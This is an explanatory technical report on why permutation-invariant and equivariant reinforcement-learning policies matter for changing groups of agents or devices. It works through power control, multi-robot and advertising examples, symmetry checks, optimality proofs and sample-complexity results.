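# Why permutation symmetry matters for reinforcement-learning policies over variable-sized sets of agents or devices

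## Policies, sets of devices and arbitrary labels

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting a numerical reward. Engineers use it when they cannot specify the right decision in advance but can score the outcome, as in driving in traffic, steering a team of drones, or dividing a cell tower's transmit power among users. Many of these problems involve a group whose membership changes. Phones join and leave the tower, a drone's battery dies, and cars move in and out of sensor range. The program has to store the members in some order, so each gets an index (user 1, user 2, user 3), which usually means nothing. The question is what a controller gains if it is designed not to depend on that index, and in particular whether it can then handle a group of any size.

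### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, and the agent (the decision-maker) picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a) and gives a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

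A value function predicts the return. The most important one here, Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knows Q for the best possible policy can choose the best action by picking the one with the highest value. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, Q, or both.

*Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that drives a car on a simulated highway. The state contains the car's speed, whether there is a lane to its left and right, and the relative distance, speed and lane of every vehicle within 80 metres ahead or behind. Only the list of other vehicles varies in length. The car can keep its lane, move left or move right. The reward is 1 minus the relative gap between the car's actual and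 desired speeds, with a further 0.01 subtracted for a lane change.

Real agents rarely have the full state. They usually get only a partial observation of it, which makes the model a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If several agents each have their own observation and work for one shared reward, the model is called a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP.

### Who decides, and what it can see

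In this report, an entity is any member of the group, whether it acts for itself or a controller acts on it, and a label is an entity's index. Sets of entities occur in three arrangements.

A central controller reads the whole state and sets every entity's action. The cell tower, for example, knows all the channels and chooses all the powers. If each of N users can have one of ten power levels, there are 10ᴺ joint actions, too many to handle when N is large, so designers usually factorise the policy. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes such a controller, in which one network reads the joint history and outputs a separate action distribution for each component. The output grows in proportion to N, and each component's action can still depend on all the other components.

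Alternatively, each entity can choose its action by running a copy of the same network on its own observation. Using the same weights for every entity is called parameter sharing. Training can still use information that is missing at execution, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls any such scheme "centralised training for decentralised execution". These schemes typically use a critic, a value network Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) that scores the joint action during training and is discarded afterwards.

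An agent that acts only on its own observation can lack information it needs to choose well. In *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025) describe a warehouse robot choosing between two shelves. Which shelf it should fetch depends on where a second robot stands, so if it observes only its own position and the shelves' positions, it can't tell which one to fetch.

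Running a copy of the same network for each agent handles changing group sizes as long as the observation has a fixed length. Usually the length varies, because an agent's observation includes its neighbours, and their number changes. Parameter sharing also tends to reintroduce arbitrary labels. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), an agent's observation normally includes its index so that agents with identical weights can behave differently.

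The highway car and a robot arm that has to push several cubes to their targets both belong to the remaining arrangement, in which a single agent has a varying set of objects around it. In *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formalise this arrangement as a Markov decision process with state (u, e₁, …, e_N), where u describes the agent and each eᵢ describes an entity with its own subgoal. The reward and the dynamics treat the entity–subgoal pairs as an unordered set.

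### Invariance and equivariance

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) list what the policy knows about n entities, let σ be any re-indexing of them (a permutation), and write σ·x for the same list in the new order. A function f is permutation invariant if

f(σ·x) = f(x) for every σ,

and permutation equivariant if

f(σ·x) = σ·f(x) for every σ.

The average of a list is invariant to the order of its numbers. Doubling every number is equivariant, since reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way.

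People often describe the symmetry loosely as "the output doesn't change when you re-index the entities", but the precise definition depends on whose output it is. The highway car outputs only its own lane decision, which should stay the same if the software lists the surrounding cars in another order, so its policy should be invariant. The tower outputs a power for each user. If its policy were invariant, re-indexing the users would leave the list of powers unchanged and give user 1's power to somebody else. The tower's policy should therefore be equivariant, meaning that the powers are reordered along with the users. Paulos, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*, find both properties in a team of identical robots. Swapping two robots should not affect what a third one does, so each robot's action function is invariant to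 the order of its teammates, while the team's list of actions is reordered along with the robots and is therefore equivariant.

Equivariance and invariance are one property at two levels, the whole policy and the single entity. If f is equivariant and σ leaves entity i in place while reordering the others, then f(σ·x)ᵢ = (σ·f(x))ᵢ = f(x)ᵢ, so the i-th output doesn't depend on the order of the others. Xu and colleagues show that an equivariant policy therefore amounts to a single rule g(own state, the set of states), applied once per entity. Equivariance also forces two entities with equal states to have equal outputs, because swapping them leaves x unchanged. This is a problem when two identical robots meet at a narrow door.

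Numbers make this easier to see. A base station has 10 units of power for three users whose channel gains (how much of the transmitted power arrives) are 1, 2 and 4. It divides the power in proportion to 1/gain, so that a weak channel gets more:

pₖ = 10 · (1/gₖ) / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + 1/g₃).

The reciprocals 1, 0.5 and 0.25 add up to 1.75, which gives powers of 5.71, 2.86 and 1.43. Gain times power is then 5.71 for every user, so all three receive the same signal strength. Now suppose the software swaps the first and third users.

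| | First in list | Second in list | Third in list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, original order | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Powers | 5.71 | 2.86 | 1.43 |
| Gains, after the swap | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Powers | 1.43 | 2.86 | 5.71 |

When the two outer users swap places, their powers swap with them, which is equivariance. The middle user's power stays at 2.86 because it depends on the other two through a sum, which is invariant to their order.

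The rule has this symmetry because a user's gain is all that matters about the user. Sun, Wu and Yang (2020) point out in *Improving Learning Efficiency for Wireless Resource Allocation with Symmetric Prior* that if the operator weights some users' data rates more heavily and the weight is missing from the user's state, the best policy is no longer equivariant in the rest of the state.

Some papers prove that when a task has this symmetry, so does the best policy. *Optimal Wireless Resource Allocation with Random Edge Graph Neural Networks* (2019) shows under its assumptions that optimal wireless allocations are equivariant, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal value function in their entity setting is invariant. They claim the same for any optimal policy, which is slightly too strong, because when two actions tie for best, a policy that breaks the tie by label is also optimal but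 not invariant. At least one optimal policy still ignores the labels, which is enough for a designer.

### Fixed slots and zero-padding

An ordinary feed-forward network takes a fixed-length vector. To feed it a set, engineers join the entities' features end to end, giving each entity a slot, and fill the unused slots with a constant, normally zero. This common technique is called zero-padding. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training cyber-defence agents, reserves 100 slots for computers on a network, of which 15 to 30 are in use. *LAMARL* (2025) gives each robot a fixed number of neighbour slots, fills the empty ones with zeros, and keeps only the nearest neighbours when there are too many.

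*Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a game with a varying population can be represented exactly as one with a fixed maximum population, if absent agents have a single dummy "do nothing" action and zero reward. The drawbacks of this padding appear when a network has to learn in the larger game.

The most obvious problem is that a network with five slots has no place for a sixth user. Keeping only the nearest few avoids the overflow but discards information, and Huegle and colleagues show a traffic scene in which the omitted car is the one that should determine the lane change. Adding spare slots doesn't solve the problem by itself either. In the first layer, the training update to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so if a slot held zero throughout training, its weights stayed at their random starting values (or merely shrank, if the training penalises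 large weights). The first entity to fill that slot at deployment is then processed by untrained weights.

Zeros in empty slots can also look like real data. For a robot that records neighbours by relative position, zeros describe a neighbour at the robot's own position. For the tower, a zero describes a user with a dead channel, and the 1/gain rule would send all the power to that nonexistent user. The network therefore needs a mask, an extra input that marks which slots are real, or it has to learn the difference from experience.

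An ordinary network is sensitive to the order in which users are labelled. Each first-layer weight belongs to one input slot, so what the network has learned about the user in slot 1 does not carry over to the same user in slot 3. Three users with different gains can appear in 3! = 6 orders. If they can occupy any of five slots, 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 input vectors describe the same physical situation. Each user should get the same power in all 60 cases, but nothing in the network's structure ensures this.

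How much reordering the inputs harms a policy depends on its training. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, trained a small feed-forward network to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. Its average score fell from 593 to 38 when they shuffled its five inputs. This shows that the network's weights are tied to input slots, but it doesn't measure the benefit of a symmetric policy for interchangeable entities, because the inputs came from different sensors (position, velocity, angle). Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, offer closer evidence from a team of three identical simulated robots. They trained the team with a transformer, which has no inherent sense of order, but added learned markers for each robot's identity and list position. Listing the robots in a random order changed about half of the actions the policy rated best.

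Shuffling the entities during training is an obvious way to teach a policy to ignore their order. Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, argue that the training data would have to include every ordering, because two orderings, unlike two rotations of a picture, have no meaningful midpoint. That seems too pessimistic. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained drones to collect data from ground sensors, once with a padded ordinary network and once with a network that masks absent entities and pools the rest without regard to order. Both ended near 100% success. Each drone's observation had 12 sensor slots, which allow 479 million orderings, but training lasted only 25 million steps. Either the padded network generalized a good deal across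 orderings, or the simulator already listed the nearest sensors in a regular order. The padded network took 9.8 million steps to reach a steady 90% success, and the masked network took 5.3 million. These figures come from one training run each, and the networks differ in masking as well as in how they treat order, so the gap can't be attributed to ordering alone.

### Two claims, one of which doesn't follow

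The case for permutation symmetry rests on two claims. The first is that a policy with the right symmetry is independent of labels. It behaves the same however the software numbers the entities, so it doesn't have to learn from experience that the numbering is irrelevant. The second is size generalisation, which means that the policy performs well with a number of entities that never occurred in training, ideally without any further training (zero-shot). *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) reports that algorithms in the field commonly assume a fixed population, so the promise of size generalisation is a large part of the attraction.

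Permutation equivariance does not guarantee that a policy performs well with different numbers of entities. A permutation reorders n entities without changing n, so equivariance constrains the policy at each size separately. For example, a rule that divides the power in proportion to 1/gain when there are three users and switches the transmitter off when there are four is equivariant at both sizes. The two properties are easy to confuse because the usual ways of making a network equivariant also let it accept any number of entities. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a power-control network with the same number of weights for any number of users, but a network that accepts ten users may not serve them well.

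A trained network won't usually do anything so perverse, since it uses the same weights at both sizes, but sharing weights doesn't guarantee that a policy learned at one size will work at another. In a footnote, Xu and colleagues leave open how a function learned at one size relates to what the same weights compute at another. According to *Size Generalization for Resource Allocation with Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Sun and Yang, 2022), success also requires the network's output for one user to change in the same way as the correct allocation as the number of users grows. In the tower example, adding a fourth user must lower everyone else's power, and a policy that has only ever divided 10 units among three users has had no chance to learn by how much.

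A policy can also generalise to larger teams without a permutation-symmetric network. The padded, order-sensitive network that Lamenza and colleagues trained on teams of up to eight drones also worked with teams of up to 20, and it finished missions faster as the team grew. This worked because each drone observed only its seven nearest teammates, so its input looked much the same in a team of 20 as in a team of eight.

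## Checking that the labels do not matter to the task

A policy that ignores labels can perform as well as one that uses them only if the task does not depend on the labels. This condition fails, for example, when users' data rates are weighted differently but the weights are missing from the users' states. A designer can look for such cases before choosing a neural network.

### Five comparisons

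Write down, for each entity, every feature that affects what happens to it. For a user of the cell tower these could be the channel gain and the amount of data waiting. Anything that belongs to no single entity, such as the time of day, goes into a shared part of the state. Then pick a re-indexing σ, reorder the entities' features to get σ·s, and reorder their actions in the same way to get σ·a. The labels are arbitrary if all of the following hold for every state, joint action and re-indexing:

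1. Transitions: T(σ·s′ | σ·s, σ·a) = T(s′ | s, a).
2. Reward: R(σ·s, σ·a) = R(s, a).
3. Constraints: the task permits σ·a in σ·s exactly when it permits a in s.
4. Observations: each entity observes what it observed before, so the list of observations comes out reordered and otherwise unchanged.
5. Stopping rule: the episode ends in σ·s exactly when it ends in s.

If a single agent acts among a set of objects, as the highway car does, renumbering the objects usually leaves its action unchanged. But an action that refers to an object by its number has to change with the numbering. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles, a unit can choose to attack enemy 1, enemy 2 and so on, as Chen and Zhang (2024) describe in *E(3)-Equivariant Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the enemies are renumbered, those actions must be renumbered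 too.

If a task passes the check for each of the n − 1 swaps between neighbours in the list, in every state, it passes for all n! re-indexings, because any reordering is a chain of such swaps. For ten users, that means checking nine swaps instead of more than 3.6 million re-indexings.

### Testing a simulator or a log

Reading the specification is a start, but code often contains rules that the specification omits. With a simulator, the test is mechanical. The tester saves a state, applies a joint action and records the result. The tester then restores the state, swaps two entities along with everything the program stores about them, swaps their actions, and steps the simulator again. After undoing the swap in the second result, the tester compares all five items with the first.

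Random numbers complicate the comparison because many simulators draw them in list order, so with the same seed the noise that hit user 1 before the swap hits user 3 after it. The tester can attach the noise to each entity so that it moves with the swap, or compare averages over many runs. If the reward has a standard deviation of 5, then 1,000 runs with each ordering give a difference with a standard error of 5 · √(2/1000) ≈ 0.22, enough to detect a gap of about half a unit.

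The test should use random actions as well as the current controller's, because the controller's actions can hide an asymmetry. Suppose the tower's three users have gains 1, 2 and 4, each user's data rate is log₂(1 + gain × power), and the reward counts user 1's rate twice. The 1/gain rule gives every user the same signal strength and hence the same rate, 2.75, so the reward is 10.99 both before and after swapping users 1 and 3. With equal powers of 3.33, the same swap changes the reward from 11.0 to 12.7, which shows that the labels matter.

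Logged data have the same weakness, since they cover only what the old controller did. They can't be rerun with the users swapped, but they can show whether an entity's index helps to predict what happens next. The test is to train one model to predict each entity's next state from the recorded features, train a second with the index as an extra input, and compare their errors on days that neither model saw. If the index lowers the error, it stands in for a feature that is missing from the records. A cruder test is to average the first model's errors by index. If machine 3 runs two degrees hotter than predicted week after week, it isn't interchangeable with the others, at least on the recorded features.

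Mou, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a related comparison in *Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, using seven days of records from Taobao's advertising system. They trained a model with the symmetry built in and an ordinary fully connected network to predict advertisers' next states and rewards. On separate data, the symmetric model's mean absolute error was 0.381, against 0.404 for the ordinary one. This fits the idea that the labels are arbitrary but doesn't prove it, because the two networks also differ in design, and restricting a model to symmetric functions can reduce error when data are scarce even if the labels carry a little information.

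A trained policy can also hint at whether the labels matter. Chen and Zhang trained ordinary networks on Cooperative Navigation, a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. They then rotated the scene by eleven different angles and measured how closely the chosen movements rotated with it. The match improved during training, although nothing in the networks enforced it. The same measurement is easy to make with re-indexing in place of rotation. A rising score suggests that the task is symmetric, but a flat score is inconclusive because the network may have failed to learn the symmetry.

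### Why a symmetric task has a symmetric best policy

If the task passes this check, the policy sees the full state, and rewards are bounded and discounted, then re-indexing never changes the best achievable return, and at least one optimal policy is equivariant.

**The optimal value is invariant.** For any policy π, define π_σ(a | s) = π(σ·a | σ·s), which does in state s what π would do in σ·s, converted back to the old numbering. Because the transitions and the stopping rule match, each history s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is exactly as likely under π_σ as the reordered history σ·s₀, σ·a₀, σ·s₁, σ·a₁, … is under π. The rewards also match, so the two histories earn the same return. If some policy can earn a given return from σ·s, another can therefore earn it from s, and vice versa. The best achievable return is then the same from both states, V\*(σ·s) = V\*(s), and the same reasoning gives Q\*(σ·s,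 σ·a) = Q\*(s, a).

**Averaging keeps a policy optimal.** Let π\* be any policy that is optimal from every state, perhaps one that favours user 1 whenever two choices tie. Average its distribution over joint actions across all n! re-indexings:

π̄(a | s) = (1/n!) Σ_σ π\*(σ·a | σ·s).

If π̄ plays a joint action a with positive probability in s, then π\* plays σ·a in σ·s for some permutation σ. Since π\* is optimal, σ·a is a best action in σ·s. Q\* and V\* are invariant, so a is also a best action in s. Since π̄ plays only best actions, it is optimal.

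The averaged policy π̄ is equivariant. Re-indexing both the state and the action by some τ replaces each σ in the sum with the combination of σ and τ. As σ goes through every re-indexing, so does this combination. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order, and π̄(τ·a | τ·s) = π̄(a | s).

As an example of this averaging, take two transmitters that interfere with each other. Let every channel gain be 1, let each transmitter send with power 10 or stay off, and let transmitter i's rate be log₂(1 + pᵢ/(1 + pⱼ)), where pⱼ is the other's power. The total rate is 1.87 if both send and 3.46 if only one does. A policy that always picks transmitter 1 is optimal, but it depends on the labels. The averaged policy chooses (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, so the total rate is still always 3.46 and the policy no longer depends on the labels.

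The result concerns distributions over *joint* actions. A central controller can toss one coin to choose which transmitter to switch on, but two identical transmitters that each toss their own coin will sometimes both send or both stay silent. A deterministic equivariant policy also fails, because it must give identical transmitters equal power, and (10, 10) and (0, 0) are both worse than switching on only one.

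If no two entities have the same features, some optimal policy is both equivariant and deterministic. To construct it, the designer can put each set of entities in a standard order, say sorted by gain, choose a best joint action for that order, and permute the action to match any other order. These choices never conflict, because every non-trivial re-indexing changes the list.

Published versions of the result differ in how they treat ties. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2021) defines the joint policy as a distribution over joint actions and states that symmetric optimal policies exist under central control, the setting of the proof above. Chen and Zhang cover any group of transformations, not just permutations, and include the observations in their definition. They prove that the optimal value is invariant, but for the policy they take the joint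 action with the highest Q\*, which does not account for ties. Averaging over the tied actions fixes this, but the resulting policy may need the shared coin, whereas Chen and Zhang claim the result for agents that choose independently.

### When entities act separately

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, asked when agents that choose independently can share one policy at no cost. They call a cooperative task a homogeneous Markov game if it meets three conditions:

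- All agents have the same set of actions, and the state splits into one local state per agent, with the same set of possible local states for each.
- Re-indexing the agents leaves the transition probabilities unchanged and reorders the agents' individual rewards in the same way.
- Each agent has an observation function that maps the full state one-to-one into a common observation space, and re-indexing the agents reorders the list of observations in the same way.

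Under these conditions, according to their theorem, the best return is the same whether each agent has its own policy on the full state, each has its own policy on its observation, or all agents share a single policy on their observations. In every case the agents draw their actions independently.

Their illustration has three agents standing left, middle and right, each facing a triangle that points up or down. If the number of upward triangles is even, the team scores when each agent goes the way its triangle points. If it is odd, the team scores when each agent goes the opposite way. Each agent sees its own position and all three triangles, listed clockwise from its own. All three can therefore follow the same rule, because each can count the upward triangles and see which way its own points.

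The observation condition is too strict as written once there are three agents. Swapping the indices of agents 2 and 3 must leave agent 1's observation unchanged, but the observation function must also be one-to-one, so different states must give different observations. Both requirements can hold only if agents 2 and 3 always have the same local state. The triangle game violates the condition because agent 1 sees the same thing whichever of the other two stands in the middle. A workable version requires the observation to reveal everything except how the other agents are numbered.

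A more serious problem arises when two agents have identical local states. Chen and colleagues start their proof from an optimal policy in which agent i does in state s what agent j would do after the two swap places. If i and j have the same local state, the swap changes nothing, so both must use the same action distribution in s. The three conditions don't guarantee that such an optimal policy exists.

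Interchangeable agents can still need different policies to get the best score, as the XOR game shows. The game has one state, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team scores 1 if they choose differently. Both agents have the same actions and the same local state, swapping them changes neither reward nor transitions, and the observation condition holds automatically because there is only one state. With separate policies, agent 1 can always play 0 and agent 2 can always play 1, so the team always scores. With a shared policy that plays 0 with probability p, the agents differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than ½. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a shared policy can't learn an optimal solution to this game.

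Chen and colleagues do discuss a similar game, from earlier work by Kuba and colleagues, in which the team scores only if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1. They exclude it because of its observations, but it already fails the reward condition because its reward depends on the agents' numbers. If either agent may be the one that plays 0, the reward no longer depends on the numbering, and the observation condition doesn't rule out the remaining problem.

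The theorem holds, with the corrected observation condition, if no two agents ever share a local state. The sorting argument above then gives a deterministic optimal policy in which each agent can compute its action from its own observation. Robots moving on a continuous plane almost always meet this requirement, since two of them rarely have exactly the same position and velocity. Agents in a small grid, or devices described by a few coarse readings, often don't meet it.

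"No cost" also refers to the best policy that exists, which training may not find. Chen and colleagues had agents repeatedly average their policy weights with one another, which pulls them towards a common policy. This always helped when the agents communicated sparingly, but it sometimes hurt when all of them exchanged everything, for instance in a task where predators chase prey. The researchers suggest that similar policies explore less.

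### Power control and advertising auctions

*Optimal Wireless Resource Allocation with Random Edge Graph Neural Networks*, by Eisen and Ribeiro, contains a proposition for wireless networks that mirrors the general proof. The state includes a matrix H whose entry for a pair of links gives the channel from one link's transmitter to the other's receiver, so re-indexing the links reorders the rows and columns of H together. Eisen and Ribeiro assume that reordering the users doesn't change the network's overall utility or its set of constraints, and that reordering channels and powers reorders the users' rewards in the same way. They compare two networks whose channel statistics are the same up to a re-indexing. If the second network uses the first network's powers, reordered to match, its average rewards are the first network's in the new order. It therefore has the same utility and meets the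 same constraints, so reordering an optimal allocation for one network gives an optimal allocation for the other.

The designer chooses the utility and the constraints, and so can make them symmetric. The reward assumption depends on the physics, and it holds in the paper's examples, which include power control with interference and control systems that share a random-access channel.

Eisen and Ribeiro also state that the optimal allocation within one network is equivariant, but this needs a further condition. Constraints on long-run averages can make the best action depend on a user's history. Suppose the operator promises each user a minimum average rate, and user 1 is behind a hill while user 2 has a clear view of the tower. When both happen to have the same gain, the best policy may favour user 1, because such a gain is rare for user 1. Equivariance within one network follows if re-indexing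 the users leaves the channel statistics unchanged, or if each user's features include its long-run channel quality. The difficulty doesn't arise in their simulations, because all transmitters share one power budget and the objective is the plain sum of their rates.

In a sequel, *Learning Decentralized Wireless Resource Allocations with Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Eisen and Ribeiro (2021) let each transmitter decide using delayed information from its neighbours. They give all transmitters the same function, so the policy is independent of labels by design. That leaves open whether separate functions could do better, as they can in the XOR game.

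In the advertising case, software bids for ad slots on an advertiser's behalf. Mou and colleagues first learn a model of the market from real data, then train one advertiser's policy while the competitors' policies stay fixed. Their proof covers the market model. At each time step, a table G records which advertiser wins each slot, and a table V records what each slot is worth to each advertiser. Both tables have one row per slot and one column per advertiser. An advertiser's reward is the sum, over slots, of its entry in G times its entry in V. Reordering the advertisers reorders the columns of both tables, and therefore the rewards, in the same way. The same argument, with a table of prices, applies to costs, which determine each advertiser's remaining budget.

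The argument assumes that the order of the advertisers doesn't affect the auction. Mou and colleagues justify this by saying that the order can't change the result, but that would need to be checked in a real auction with several filtering and ranking stages. They also conclude that re-indexing never changes the reward of the advertiser being trained, who is last in the list. That is true only if the re-indexing leaves this advertiser in place or keeps track of its new position. If the last advertiser won slots worth 30 and the first won slots worth 12, swapping them changes the last entry in the list of rewards from 30 to 12.

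In live tests on 3,000 advertisers over ten days, the full method won slots worth 4.4%, 7.2% and 3.9% more than those won by three existing bidding methods. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the symmetry, because the method also penalises uncertain predictions and trains on simulated data. The model's accuracy is more informative. A simple hand-built auction simulator had a mean absolute error of 1.253, more than three times that of either learned model, so nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from learning the model from data.

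### Where labels hide

Some dependence on labels is intentional. For example, a scheduler may serve users in list order until capacity runs out because the operator sorted them by contract. The priority is then part of the task, and the remedy is to include it in each user's state. Eisen and Ribeiro point out that otherwise, when the users are reordered, an equivariant network reorders the powers with them, but the weights in the objective stay with the old positions and so apply to the wrong users.

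Tie-breaking rules are harder to find. For example, when two robots step towards the same cell, the simulator might give it to the one it processes first, and when two bids are equal, the code might take the first maximum in the list. A test on random continuous states may never produce a tie, so the tester has to construct some. Replacing "lowest index wins" with a random draw restores the symmetry, because the check compares the probabilities of outcomes.

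Opponents and other scripted characters belong to the environment, so their behavior is part of the transitions. Chen and Zhang note that the enemies in StarCraft may not follow the symmetry of the battlefield, which would break that symmetry for the whole task. Similarly, a script that attacks the lowest-numbered unit in range breaks the symmetry between labels.

An entity's index can also encode its place in a physical network. If machine 3 feeds machine 4, swapping only their readings describes a different situation in the factory. The designer should store the connections explicitly and reorder them along with the machines. Van der Pol and colleagues do this for traffic lights. Their state has an entry for each light and one for each pair of lights that can communicate, which includes the direction from one to the other. The same applies to timing. Wang and colleagues allow transmitters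 to update at different times and build each transmitter's activity into the channel matrix, so its schedule moves with it when the numbering changes.

Memory is easy to miss because it is part of the policy, not the task. A recurrent network carries a summary of the past from step to step, often one per slot. If a phone leaves and another takes its slot, the new phone gets the old one's summary. Each summary has to stay with its entity and reset when the entity leaves. Swapping two entities at the start of an episode can't reveal this fault because all the memories are still blank. The tester has to swap them partway through, memories included, and check whether their later actions swap too.

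## What ignoring labels saves, and how it has been measured

If a task passes the check, a policy that ignores labels can be optimal. How much training data it saves depends on how many labelled situations differ only in how the agents or devices are numbered. In small cases, a designer can count them.

### Counting states with and without labels

Ten machines can each be in one of five conditions, from new to broken, so a list of each machine's condition can take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 values. If the machines are interchangeable, only the number in each condition matters. Each set of counts corresponds to a row of ten dots and four dividers, with the dividers splitting the dots into five groups. The dividers can occupy any 4 of the 14 positions, so there are C(14, 4) = 1,001 states. A table with one entry per state is therefore about 9,756 times smaller when labels are ignored.

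The saving is much smaller than the 10! = 3,628,800 that people often quote, which is the number of ways to number ten machines, because swapping two machines in the same condition leaves the list unchanged. A state with c₁ machines in the first condition, c₂ in the second and so on appears as 10!/(c₁! c₂! c₃! c₄! c₅!) different lists. That is one list if all ten machines are new, and 113,400, the maximum, if two machines are in each condition. The average over the 1,001 states is 9,756. A state appears as 10! lists only if every machine is in a different condition, which is impossible with five conditions. With 1,000 conditions per machine, most states are of that kind, and the saving rises to about 3.5 million.

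| Machines (five conditions each) | Labelled states | Unlabelled states | Saving | Number of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 35 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 126 | 25 | 120 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 | 9,756 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 10,626 | 9 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Reinforcement learning usually has to learn about pairs of states and actions. Suppose the controller can repair each machine or leave it alone. Each machine then has ten combinations of condition and action, so there are 10¹⁰ labelled pairs and C(19, 9) = 92,378 unlabelled ones, a reduction by a factor of about 108,000. Repairing two new machines differs from repairing two broken ones, so multiplying the 1,001 unlabelled states by the 11 possible numbers of repairs would give the wrong count.

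These figures apply to a table with a separate entry for every case. A neural network generalises between cases, so even an order-sensitive one doesn't have to visit 10 billion pairs. The figures measure the redundancy in the problem, and the speed-up in training can be very different.

### What learning theory proves

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, gave the first proof that building in a symmetry strictly lowers the error on new data. Earlier results had only tightened upper bounds on the error. They studied linear regression with normally distributed inputs and a symmetric true relationship, and compared the ordinary least-squares fit with the same fit averaged over the symmetry. When there are more than d + 1 training examples, the ordinary fit's expected error is higher by

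noise variance × (weights in an ordinary map − free weights in a symmetric map) / (n − d − 1),

where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs.

Suppose each of ten machines reports one reading and the model predicts one number per machine. An ordinary linear map has 100 weights. A permutation-equivariant one has two, because each prediction must be one weight times the machine's own reading plus another weight times the sum of all readings. With 111 examples, the ordinary map's error beyond the unavoidable noise, summed over the ten outputs, equals the noise variance. The equivariant map's is 2% of that. The error is fifty times smaller because the map has 2 weights instead of 100, not because ten machines can be ordered in 10! ways.

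The factorial does appear for more flexible models. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied a method that predicts from similarities to the training examples and can fit any sufficiently smooth function. For sets of m elements with continuous features, they proved that invariance helps as much as having m! times as many examples. The full factorial applies because continuous readings almost never coincide. The error falls more slowly than 1/n, in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where n is the number of examples, d is the total number of readings, and s measures how smooth the function is. For ten machines with one reading each and s = 10, the exponent is −2/3, so 10! times as many examples would reduce the error bound about 24,000-fold.

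The saving is smaller with realistic amounts of data. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), the gain grows with the number of examples and can reach the full size of the symmetry group (here, the number of re-indexings) only in the limit. With few examples, a model can fit only simple functions, and a fairly large share of these are already symmetric. Among linear functions of ten readings, for instance, one direction out of ten is symmetric (the sum). That share is far larger than one in 3.6 million, where 3.6 million is the number of ways to re-index ten readings.

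Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tried to measure the gain directly. The networks classified points in a plane by a pattern of n petals, which looks the same after a rotation by 1/n of a turn. Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five networks reached 80% accuracy. All the networks had exactly 1,185 weights, so size could not explain any difference. Theory predicts that each doubling of n should double the advantage of the symmetric network. The estimated factor was 2.4, but the more conservative of two confidence intervals included the possibility of no advantage, and a repeat with a finer range of training-set sizes was inconclusive.

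A control with the wrong symmetry gave a clearer result. It averaged over the same number of copies, but rotated them by the wrong angle, and did worse than a network with no symmetry. This gives designers a reason to check first whether the labels matter, since treating different machines as interchangeable may increase the amount of data needed.

Adly also trained an ordinary network on all n rotated copies of each example. This network did worse than the symmetric one when it was given a single copy at test time, but matched it exactly when its outputs were averaged over all the copies. Averaging over 3.6 million orderings is impractical, but *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves that a small random sample of the transformations can recover the full statistical benefit. This weakens Pedersen and Risi's argument that a network would have to train on every ordering.

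### When the policy collects its own data

Most of this theory assumes independent training examples from a fixed distribution. A reinforcement-learning policy influences which states it visits, and its targets often include its own estimates of future value, so the saving needs a separate proof in this setting.

Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances*, express the saving in terms of regret, the total return that a learner loses against the best policy while it is learning. For a standard algorithm that stores Q in a table, the known bound on regret after T episodes grows as √(H³ · P · T), where H is the length of an episode and P the number of state–action pairs. If the learner uses the symmetry, P counts only pairs that differ by more than a re-indexing, which reduces it from 10 billion to 92,378 in the repair problem. The regret bound then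 falls by a factor of about 330 (√108,000), and the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss per episode below a given level falls by a factor of about 108,000.

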